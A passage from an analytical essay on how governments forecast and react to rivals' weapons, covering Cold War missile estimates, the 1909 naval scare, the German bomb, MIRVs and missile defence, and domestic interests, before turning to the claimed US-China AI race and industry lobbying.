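| **All** | **51** | **49** | **42** | |

The percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because each total included weapons that the Americans could already see. Suppose a rival has 1,000 launchers, analysts expect it to reach 1,100, and it ends up with 1,300. The forecast of the total is 15 percent too low, but the rival has added three times as many launchers as expected. Wohlstetter compared the increases alone and found that the Soviet Union had added on average three times as many ICBM launchers as the middle of the American forecast range, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

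Analysts' forecasts were much more accurate for launchers already under construction. An ICBM silo took about a year and a half to finish, so a satellite could photograph it long before it held a missile. Forecasts of how many of these launchers would be complete by a given date were on average 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine-launched missiles. The large errors came from guessing how many more silos the Soviet leaders would decide to build.

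Those guesses depended on a theory, held by many American strategists, that about 200 ICBMs would be enough to deter an attack by threatening cities. The strategists assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In April 1965, when the Soviet force was near that level, McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets were seeking a force as large as America's. By his own department's figures, the Soviet force grew from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967. Officials and outside advisers also mistook pauses in construction for the end of the programme. Bad weather or preparations for a new missile may have caused those pauses.

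The 51 forecasts are repeated predictions about four forces, so a single wrong belief about Soviet aims could spoil most of them. They show a persistent bias over one decade, which is a weaker finding than 49 errors in 51 independent tests would be. But the intelligence estimates erred in the same direction. Garthoff reports that in 1964 the agencies expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970. The Air Force, whose estimates were not usually too low, expected 600 to 900, and the actual number was 1,371.

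Wohlstetter thought that officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly, and he did not conclude that governments generally underestimate their rivals. He also thought that even an overestimate need not lead to a build-up.

### Two errors of similar size

*Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a later study by the CIA's own historians, similarly found that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, though the later error was a much smaller share of the force.

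Two American forecasts of Soviet launchers missed by almost the same number in opposite directions. In February 1960, the middle of the joint range for mid-1963 was 400 launchers. The Soviet Union had 91 by then, so the forecast was 309 too high. In October 1963, the middle of the range for 1969 was 550. The Soviet Union had 858 by then, so the forecast was 308 too low. The first forecast was more than four times the real force, and the second was about two-thirds of it.

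The errors were probably connected. Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters to the opposite extreme. Garthoff traces the alarm of the 1970s partly to the low forecasts of 1963 to 1968, because officials became worried when the Soviet force grew larger than they had expected. If both are right, a government correcting one mistake should be careful not to overcorrect.

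The agencies also misjudged which missiles the Soviet Union wanted most. In early 1960 they expected it to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, but it built 709. Wohlstetter reckoned that the underestimate of these missiles for 1963 roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs. American analysts cared most about missiles that could hit the United States and assumed Soviet planners did too, but Soviet planners were at least as worried about the NATO and American nuclear forces close to their borders.

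Wohlstetter's critics could accept his arithmetic and still object to the period and measure he chose. The forecasts he used begin in 1962, just after the missile gap, and cover only the number of missiles and bombers. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, considered a longer period and a broader measure in The New York Review of Books in March 1979. He named Wohlstetter as a hard-liner and argued that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the official worst case. He conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM build-up of the late 1960s.

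Kistiakowsky's best example was missile defence. In the late 1960s, while the Secretary of Defense was underestimating Soviet missiles, many in the Pentagon insisted that a network of air-defence sites across the Soviet Union could also stop American missiles. The CIA gradually concluded that it could not. Garthoff recounts that national estimates of the time raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for missile defence. The Soviet Union later accepted a treaty limit of 100. Kistiakowsky also recalled that in 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird described a new Soviet missile with three warheads as a weapon for destroying American silos. A Pentagon colleague backed Laird by claiming that the missile could aim each warhead at a separate target. It could not, and the Soviet Union did not test a missile with that ability until 1973.

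Wohlstetter and Kistiakowsky were mostly describing different things. Wohlstetter counted launchers and aircraft, while Kistiakowsky's examples from the 1960s concern what a weapon could do, which was often unclear from a photograph of a silo or a radar. But Americans did not always overestimate the quality of Soviet weapons. In his second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, Wohlstetter pointed out that around 1960 they had underestimated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs.

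Much less is known about Soviet estimates of American forces. Garthoff thinks the available evidence suggests that the Soviets considerably exaggerated Western strength and the West's willingness to start a war. He also faults American estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed. They seldom considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones, including those the United States had built because of earlier estimates.

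### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s the argument moved from the number of Soviet missiles to their quality. Both superpowers were fitting their ICBMs with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The Soviet Union had first deployed such missiles in 1974, and by the end of the decade they carried more than 3,000 warheads. Many Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy nearly all of the 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in their silos. They called the years before the United States could deploy new missiles a "window of vulnerability".

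Whether the window existed depended on accuracy, because a warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads fall. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared the American estimates with Soviet flight-test results in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's leadership.

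| | US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first MIRVed ICBMs | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Accuracy of the upgraded versions | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
| Strength of Soviet silos | 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 at most, and 150 or less for about 40% of silos |
| ICBM warheads in the late 1980s | about 10,000 | a plan for 6,200–6,500 |

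A hypothetical example illustrates how much the accuracy figures mattered. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo only if it lands within 250 metres, that every missile works, and that the warheads' errors are independent. If the circular error probable is also 250 metres, one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have a 75 percent chance. If it is 375 metres, the middle of the Soviet range, the chance for one warhead is 1 − 0.5^((250/375)²), or about 27 percent, and for two it is about 46 percent. After an attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads each, about 540 would survive instead of 250.

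American intelligence agencies reported in 1981 that two Soviet warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and that this share would rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates from Soviet figures for accuracy and explosive power that the Soviet Union did not reach the capability the agencies had credited it with in 1981 until 1991, and then only barely.

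Part of the change in the American estimates came from Team B, a panel set up in 1976 to make an alternative assessment of the intelligence on Soviet strategic forces. The intelligence agencies had thought that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles were accurate to no better than 470 metres. Team B disputed this, and after 1976 the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. Their original figure had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, so the revision increased the error.

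The revision was too small to create a window of vulnerability by itself. But in October 1977, the Soviet Union began testing upgraded versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the more accurate generation they had expected in the early to mid-1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy. They were right that the Soviets were trying to improve accuracy but overestimated the improvement.

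Team B had a larger effect on how the agencies judged Soviet intentions. It argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first, and later national estimates adopted much of this view. The overestimate of Soviet missile accuracy made the argument more persuasive. A country that only wants to retaliate against cities has little use for very precise warheads, so a government that overestimates its rival's precision may also conclude that the rival is greedy.

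Podvig argues that the Soviet programme was mainly meant to ensure that missiles could survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviet Union spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, early warning and radiation-resistant electronics. It also developed a much more accurate guided warhead, but did not deploy it in those years. He attributes most of the build-up to the inertia of the defence industry. His claim about retaliation is less certain than the test results, since a state that wanted to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive. But the decision not to deploy the guided warhead supports his claim, because a country set on destroying silos would probably have wanted the extra accuracy.

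The fear also rested on the mistaken assumption that a Soviet attack would be safe if the missiles were accurate enough. Better intelligence about accuracy would not have corrected this. Kistiakowsky pointed out that fewer than a quarter of American strategic warheads were in Minuteman silos, and that several thousand others, on submarines and bombers, would survive. According to a 1980 national estimate, the submarines, bombers and surviving ICBMs could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value.

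The window of vulnerability nonetheless helped win support for the MX, a large new ICBM, and the submarine-launched Trident II missile. It later did the same for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in the existing, supposedly vulnerable Minuteman silos.

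That year the Soviet Union decided to develop two missiles accurate to about 220 metres, which it deployed in 1988. They were as accurate as American analysts had judged Soviet missiles to be a decade before. Podvig does not claim that the American programmes caused this decision, and if he is right about the Soviet defence industry, it might have built the missiles anyway.

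## Reactions to weapons a rival has not yet built

The Soviet Union decided in 1983 to develop accurate missiles, which entered service in 1988. The delay between deciding to build a major weapon and having it, called lead time, is often that long, and it gives governments a reason to react to forecasts.

Suppose a rival needs four years to build a weapon, outsiders notice the work after two, and a countermeasure takes five. A government that starts on the countermeasure as soon as it notices will finish in year seven, three years after the weapon enters service. To be ready in time, it would have to start a year before the rival did. Anyone who compared the dates would then conclude that this government had started the race, even though it was reacting to a weapon it expected the rival to build.

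McNamara made such forecasts a routine part of American planning. In *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, he tested American forces against a "Higher Than Expected" Soviet threat projected for the 1970s, several years ahead.

### The dreadnoughts of 1912

A country that builds faster than its rivals has less need to forecast what they will build. At the start of the twentieth century, British yards could build warships faster and in greater numbers than anyone else's. If another power enlarged its fleet, Britain could start later and still finish first. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how the Admiralty, which ran the navy, lost confidence in this advantage.

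Germany built its fleet to a published timetable under its Fleet Laws. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, German building became a primary factor in British naval decisions only after Germany passed new navy bills in 1906 and 1908. Even then, Britain was also building to defend its empire against all other powers. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain began in 1905, had opened an era of much larger battleships and shortened the useful life of the older ones, in which Britain had a long lead. Britain then tried restraint, cutting its yearly programme from four large ships in 1905 to three and then two, while Germany raised its own from two to three and then four.

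On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that this restraint had failed and that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1909). He said the Admiralty had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts, counting battlecruisers, by early 1911. It now thought Germany might have 13 during 1911, and 17 by April 1912 if Germany also hurried the four ships due to start in 1910.

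McKenna had to decide before he knew whether Germany would build its dreadnoughts faster. A dreadnought took Britain about two years to build, and the Admiralty had to order the guns, gun mountings and armour before the hull was begun. To have more ships by March 1912, it had to order the parts within the coming financial year. McKenna therefore asked for four ships, which would give Britain 16, and for the power to order parts for four more, which would bring the total to 20. "We cannot afford to run risks," he said. The public demanded all eight at once, and the government eventually ordered them.

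Seligmann shows that the Admiralty had good evidence that Germany was starting ships early. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships of the next year's programme, and the British naval attaché confirmed it. The following February Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms maker Vickers, went to look at the yards. The Schichau works in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that it had begun the keel of a large battleship, although the contract was not due until April. Dawson also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

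Captain Slade, Britain's head of naval intelligence, calculated that if Germany ordered early, it could start its ships about fourteen months before Britain awarded the contracts for its own ships of the same year. He saw no reason Germany could not finish its ships in little more than two years.

At the end of March Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted that it had promised the yards contracts for two ships the previous autumn. He said that the office had wanted a better price, that the Schichau yard had begun work to avoid dismissing men, and that delivery was still due 36 months after April 1909. His account turned out to be true, and neither ship entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because a monopoly supplier delivered armour late and the naval office kept changing designs. British visitors had seen the excellent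 yards and gun factories but not these delays. The Admiralty had feared that Germany might have as many as 21 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Germany had ten by then, and did not have 21 until after the war began.

The Admiralty was thus right that Germany had started ships early, but it wrongly inferred that Germany would finish them early. The previous attaché later wrote that he had given the Admiralty an innocent explanation in August 1908, which was that German yards were starting ships early to provide work during a slump. A letter that Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, sent McKenna that month supports his account.

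Still, the Admiralty had reason to distrust this explanation. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and his eventual admission made his assurances about delivery dates less credible. Britain depended on its fleet to prevent invasion and starvation, and if it had too few dreadnoughts in 1912, it could not quickly build more. Four unnecessary ships would cost money but would still be useful later. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty was prudent to assume the worst, which is hard to dispute for the first four ships. The case for the other four is weaker. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament asked that August about Germany's assurance that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. If the assurance was honest, 16 British ships were enough, and the last four only protected Britain against the possibility that Germany was lying.

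### The German bomb

The Americans who feared a German atomic bomb had much less evidence than the Admiralty, which had seen German shipyards at work. Scientists had first split uranium in Germany, in 1938, and the country still had physicists as good as Werner Heisenberg. Many people believed that Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Germany was also collecting heavy water, for which, according to The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of any use except a uranium chain reaction. After a commando raid and bombing damaged the Norwegian plant that produced it, the Germans quickly rebuilt the plant, HistoryNet notes.

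American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the American project moved from research to production. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that "if the Germans know what we know", they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Without access to intelligence about the German project, he had taken the American timetable and assumed that equally able German scientists had started sooner. He seems to have believed the warning, which also helped him argue for speeding up his own work.

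The German scientists did understand the possibilities. But at about the time Compton was writing, Germany decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that it could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. It continued with modest research on reactors.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that Germany had no serious atomic bomb project, because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to account for and there was no sign of industrial construction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while definite possibilities remained.

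The same arithmetic that applies to a rival's intentions can be used to defend Groves. Suppose he had thought a German bomb project was as likely as not, and that the British had a 10 percent chance of missing one if it existed. Their failure to find one should have lowered his estimate from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Even a 9 percent chance of Hitler getting an atomic bomb was a strong reason to continue. In terms of the game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky used, the loss from being the only side to hold back was about as large as it could be.

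Groves also created a mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies to find out what Germany had done. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading physicists at the university. He concluded from the physicists' papers, and from interviews, laboratory inspections and tests of river water, that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies seized the German scientists and equipment in the spring of 1945.

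Fear of Germany explains the decision to build the bomb far better than it explains the last months of work on it. The work continued because the bomb had gained another purpose. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, told President Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if the target was Japan, which had no bomb to deter. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race, and he later said that his whole purpose in being there had ended.

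Germany had not been racing the United States either. In August 1945 the British told a group of captured German physicists about Hiroshima and secretly recorded their reactions. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes Heisenberg suggesting that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities, and that the weapon had nothing to do with uranium.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

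Satellites later let states watch a rival's construction sites, but could not show what a new weapon would do. In July 1964 a Corona satellite photographed launch sites with an unfamiliar layout near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and near Cherepovets. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, analysts could see fences, buildings and positions for 30 launchers at Tallinn, but no missiles or radars. The sites lay under the paths that American bombers and missiles would take towards the western Soviet Union, and nothing nearby seemed to need its own protection, which suggested a barrier meant to defend a large area. The Americans already knew that the Soviet Union was testing missile defences. In November it paraded an interceptor, which they named Galosh, through Moscow.

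The same month, the United States decided to develop independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) for its next land- and submarine-based missiles. In December the intelligence agencies said in their joint estimate that it was too early to judge the purpose of the Tallinn system.

With MIRVs, which put several warheads on each missile, American planners could answer a Soviet missile defence by sending more warheads than it had interceptors. McNamara later expected the Soviet Union to answer an American defence in the same way. Decoys and jamming might fail if the Soviet radar was better than the Americans expected, and MIRVs were the cheapest way to send enough warheads.

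The defences around Moscow did not require this. The Soviet Union planned 128 interceptors there and built 64, while by 1966 the United States had more than 1,400 long-range missiles. The Tallinn system was more worrying. The Soviet Union eventually built it at over 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 launchers in total. If each launcher could stop even one warhead, the American force might not be able to retaliate as its doctrine required. New missiles took so long to develop that waiting for proof that Tallinn could stop warheads might have left the United States without an answer. This is the best argument for the decision of 1964, and it holds without exaggerating what the satellites had seen.

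The system turned out to be a defence against aircraft. In 1966 analysts thought they had seen a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, which would have suited it to intercepting warheads in space. The next year the CIA realised that analysts had misread a shadow and that the missile had wings, which are useful only in the atmosphere. It also noted that nobody had found nuclear storage at the sites, although most analysts thought an interceptor would need a nuclear warhead. The Army and Air Force disputed the CIA's conclusion for several more years, and the last dissent disappeared from the estimates in 1971. Manteuffel suggests that the Soviet Union may have designed the system against the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that the United States had since cancelled. If so, each side had prepared for a weapon that the other never deployed.

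Manteuffel argues that the correction came too late to affect MIRVs, which the United States first tested in August 1968. But the government still had time and good financial reason to stop, because the new Minuteman missile did not enter service until 1970 and its programme cost about $12 billion. Yet better intelligence hardly mattered to the plans by then. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* describes an internal argument that the United States had little need for more information about Soviet missile defence because it had already built or programmed enough to overwhelm a far larger system than the agencies expected, though it would still need to know if the Soviet Union upgraded the Tallinn sites.

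Missile defence was also only one reason for MIRVs. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, telling Congress that the idea came from target planning in 1961 and 1962. Planners had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and only later saw that multiple warheads would also work against missile defences. McNamara also wanted more warheads per missile because they helped him resist the armed services' demands for more missiles. In 1969 Defense Secretary Laird denied that MIRVs were a response to the Moscow system, arguing that Congress had been funding the research before anyone discovered that system. Yet in 1985 he wrote that MIRVs had been "a needed hedge" against Soviet missile defence. The two statements are compatible if the Tallinn and Moscow systems gave an existing project urgency and a public justification. The United States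 would probably have developed MIRVs without them, though perhaps later.

American officials were using a possible Soviet missile defence to justify multiple warheads (MIRVs), and by 1969 President Nixon's White House was also presenting its own missile defence, Safeguard, as the answer to MIRVs that the Soviet Union did not yet have. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that Nixon cited as evidence tests in which the warheads of a large Soviet missile had landed in a pattern resembling the layout of American silos.

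The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed one reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept them. Leitenberg quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled that officials "did not really consider giving them up". They argued that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban when only the Americans had tested the technology. Krepon's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) gives the best case for keeping them. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations, Congress was hostile to defence spending, and MIRVs were a cheap way to keep up. But a panel of outside advisers had told the administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors in the Soviet Union. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs,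 though Krepon suspects he had foreseen it.

The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs on land-based missiles in the mid-1970s, about three years later than American intelligence had predicted, and on submarines in 1978. An official American history, *MIRV* (1976), asked why the Soviet Union had done so, since neither the United States nor China had extensive missile defences to overcome. Leitenberg thought the Soviet Union wanted to destroy hardened targets such as silos, and that its failure to follow the American example would have been surprising. Podvig, working later from Soviet records, gave more weight to survival and retaliation.

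### When a hedge brings on the threat

A forecast that a rival will build a weapon is self-fulfilling when hedging against the weapon causes the rival to build it. For this to happen, the rival has to learn of the hedge, feel threatened by it and be able to respond. If the rival was going to build the weapon anyway, the hedge has at most changed when the rival builds it or how many it builds.

Preparing for a rival's weapon can be worse than waiting if it makes the rival more likely to build it. In an invented example, a government will lose 10 if its rival builds a weapon and the government has no counter, but only 3 if it has one, and the counter costs 1. If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival will build the weapon whatever the government does, the expected loss is 3 without the counter and 1.9 with it, so the government should prepare. But if preparing alarms the rival and raises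 the chance to 80 percent, the expected loss with the counter is 3.4, and the government should wait. The two choices are equal if preparing raises the chance to about 67 percent. If the government prepares despite the 80 percent risk, the rival will build the weapon four times out of five, and the government will probably conclude that its forecast was right.

Britain's extra dreadnoughts had not provoked Germany into building faster by 1912, partly because German yards could not have built much faster. The Manhattan Project did not provoke a German bomb either, because Germany did not know how far the Americans had got. The Soviet Union learned of the project through spies and tested its own bomb in 1949.

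The American MIRVs, which were meant to counter a nationwide Soviet missile defence, probably helped bring about the Soviet MIRVs that Nixon was warning of in 1969. They did not lead the Soviet Union to build such a defence. Soviet leaders were watching the American programmes "with increasing unease", according to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, and the United States then declined to seek a ban while it still might have got one. It is uncertain how much difference a ban would have made, because hard-liners in Moscow also thought MIRVs necessary. But the warheads that the Soviet Union went on to deploy made Americans fear for their Minuteman silos at the end of the 1970s.

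## How domestic interests shape the reaction

The United States kept its MIRVs even after a treaty limited the Soviet missile defences that officials had cited to justify them. Cases like this support the main rival to the action-reaction account, the view that weapons programmes grow out of domestic interests. Armed services want missions and budgets, contractors want orders, and politicians do not want their opponents to call them weak. All of them can cite a foreign threat as a reason that voters will accept.

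The two accounts lead to different policies. A rival's restraint should slow a programme that is a reaction to that rival, but it will change little if the rival is only the justification, because the people who want the programme will find another reason for it.

### Doubling the requirement

At a meeting on the defence budget on 5 December 1962, McNamara advised Kennedy to buy "twice what any reasonable person would say is required" in strategic forces, according to the transcript that Arms Control Wonk published. He said that estimates of the requirement were full of uncertainties and that the United States could not risk having too few weapons.

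In the excerpts in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy said that American submarines, aircraft and missiles already carried enough to deter the Soviet Union, and added, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building." He preferred to spend generously on transport aircraft, ships and helicopters for conventional forces, which he thought the country was more likely to use.

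McNamara wanted to insure against his own ignorance. His argument did not depend on any new Soviet weapon, or on jobs or votes. His rule also kept American purchases tied to the Soviet threat, since a Soviet move that raised the estimate by 100 missiles would have led the United States to buy 200. The conversation better supports a more modest claim, that the size of a reaction is a choice. Two men with access to the same intelligence disagreed about how much to build, so the size of the American force depended partly on whose judgement prevailed in Washington.

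### Who wanted missile defence

Domestic pressure is easier to see in the decision to deploy missile defence. According to the State Department's official history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were its main promoters under Johnson, first as Nike-Zeus, then as Nike-X and Sentinel. The Army had the most to gain because it would operate the system. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) dates the Army's campaign for deployment to 1960, years before American satellites detected the new Soviet defences under construction. Those defences therefore cannot have created the Army's demand, though they helped its campaign succeed.

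Halperin, who watched the decision to deploy a missile defence system from inside the Pentagon, thought no single national purpose could explain it. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of his book on bureaucratic politics, sets out the contradictions. In January 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money that might go towards defending American missiles. In September McNamara announced a defence against China. The Joint Chiefs and leading senators then described the same system as the beginning of a large one against the Soviet Union, and the first construction was consistent with their description. Halperin argued that people in the government wanted different things, and each fought for the decision he thought best.

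*The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin, 1972) gives contractors a smaller part than critics of the arms industry might expect. It limits their influence to supplying arguments to supporters in the administration and stirring up concern in Congress. The prime contractor, AT&T, depended much less on defence work than most firms in that position, but it was still eager for the contract because it used its work on air and missile defence to help fend off an antitrust suit that would have broken up its telephone business. Halperin admitted that he guessed some of the participants' interests from the positions they took.

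Spinardi writes that Johnson feared the Republicans would use the 1968 campaign to accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap". According to Time's *The ABM*, people in Washington joked that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans, not Chinese Communists.

Within two months of taking office, Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, whose main purpose was to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack. The technical differences were slight. The most visible change was that the sites moved away from cities, where residents had begun to protest that the interceptors would attract Soviet warheads or explode by accident. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* (Noble, 2001) compares four explanations for the new rationale, including the national interest and the influence of the arms industry, and concludes that each president chose the one that suited his domestic political needs. Even Safeguard's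 supporters disagreed about its purpose. Kissinger told Nixon in March 1969 that some of them wanted only to protect the missiles, while others saw a first step towards defending the whole country against the Soviet Union.

Domestic needs explain the changing rationale for Sentinel better than they explain the whole programme. Time magazine thought that Johnson might well have halted Sentinel in the summer of 1968 if he could have arranged arms talks with Moscow. A message confirming his willingness to negotiate was on his desk, unsigned, the night the Soviet ambassador told him of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. If a Soviet decision to talk could have stopped Sentinel, the programme was at least partly about the Soviet Union.

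### The "race with ourselves"

Some critics went further than Halperin and denied that the Soviet Union influenced American weapons at all. They said the United States was in a race with itself. Congressman Les Aspin said on television in 1974 that the Defense Department's competition was "never the Soviet Union", and that the real contests were between offence and defence, and between the Army and the Navy.

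Wohlstetter replied that this thesis contradicts the action-reaction theory, although the same people sometimes held both. He accepted that bureaucratic interests mattered a great deal, but denied that they must push spending up, because many other parts of the government compete for the same money and some exist to cut spending. He also knew of no established theory of bureaucracy that predicted constant innovation and lavish spending. Bureaucracies are better known for being slow and resisting change. By his main measures, American strategic forces and budgets had been falling since the mid-1950s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the services always get what they want.

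One of Wohlstetter's own examples is a military service whose interests favoured limiting strategic weapons. A month after Sputnik, a group of naval analysts argued that the United States should aim its strategic weapons only at Soviet cities. They calculated that this would take at most 1,000 megatons, whereas attacking Soviet forces would take at least 10,000. The same study foresaw a growing role for ships and soldiers. Wohlstetter pointed out that this conclusion was convenient for the Navy, but it was also an argument for a smaller strategic arsenal.

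The end of Safeguard also counts against the "race with ourselves", because the domestic interests that got the system started could not keep it going. The Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard in August 1969, and the vice-president's casting vote saved it. The Army declared it fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost at once to shut it down, and it left service the following February, after the United States had spent more than $30 billion on it in 2010 prices. Spinardi calls this a compelling refutation of the idea that vested interests drive military technology. It refutes the strong version of that idea, that a programme cannot be stopped once it reaches production. But the 1972 treaty had already limited what Safeguard could become, and Spinardi himself finds it more puzzling that Congress ever approved a system whose effectiveness so many scientists doubted.

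### China as an argument in American politics

Several researchers have applied the domestic explanation to AI, most fully Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies are racing mainly against each other.

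*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors became power brokers in the rivalry. One of the four presents much of the evidence in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

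Companies also cite China when they want to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors when it summoned him in 2018 over Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of data centres hear the same argument. The businessman Kevin O'Leary faces strong local opposition to a huge data centre he plans in Utah. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him as saying that Americans who want China to take over their democracy should "just stop building data centers".

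Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

Abiri argues that even if the race is real, deregulation would make a country safer only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and the extra speed adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. He rejects all three conditions, and his argument does not depend on anyone being insincere. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure weakens both the case for sacrificing safety to gain a few months and the claim that Chinese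 competition is a fiction.

### Evidence that the competition is real

Officials and executives may talk about China because they are worried about it. Transformer's article acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe what they say. It also cites an Axios report that every background conversation with senior Biden officials "came back to China", and that these officials were calculating each move to keep China from getting there first. Officials choose their words for an audience when they brief journalists, but these officials were not trying to build data centres. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) also traces the language of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy commentators, who see AI's military uses as vital to national security.

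The controls on chip exports to China are harder to explain by domestic interests, because they went against the interests of one of the most powerful companies in the industry. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which buys chips to train its models, has called for tighter controls. Both cite competition with China, but their positions also fit their commercial interests, so neither is much evidence of sincerity. Still, the government cannot have been serving the whole industry when it restricted the sales, and if it had only wanted a pretext for helping companies, it would have had easier ways to do it.

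Some of the executives who had warned most loudly about China also asked for a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. People who were using China only as an excuse for speed would have had little reason to support a slowdown. Yet David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's later plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would entrench the leading companies. When critics can attribute both racing and slowing down to self-interest, they need better evidence than a list of who would benefit.

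China's aims are also open to dispute. Its main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and its government has not gathered the country's compute into one national effort. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Even if American officials are wrong that China is racing to build AGI, they could be right that it is a serious military and commercial rival.

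### Telling a reaction from a pretext

A company lobbying against a safety law would warn about China whether it feared China or only the law. Its public statements are therefore weak evidence that it fears China.

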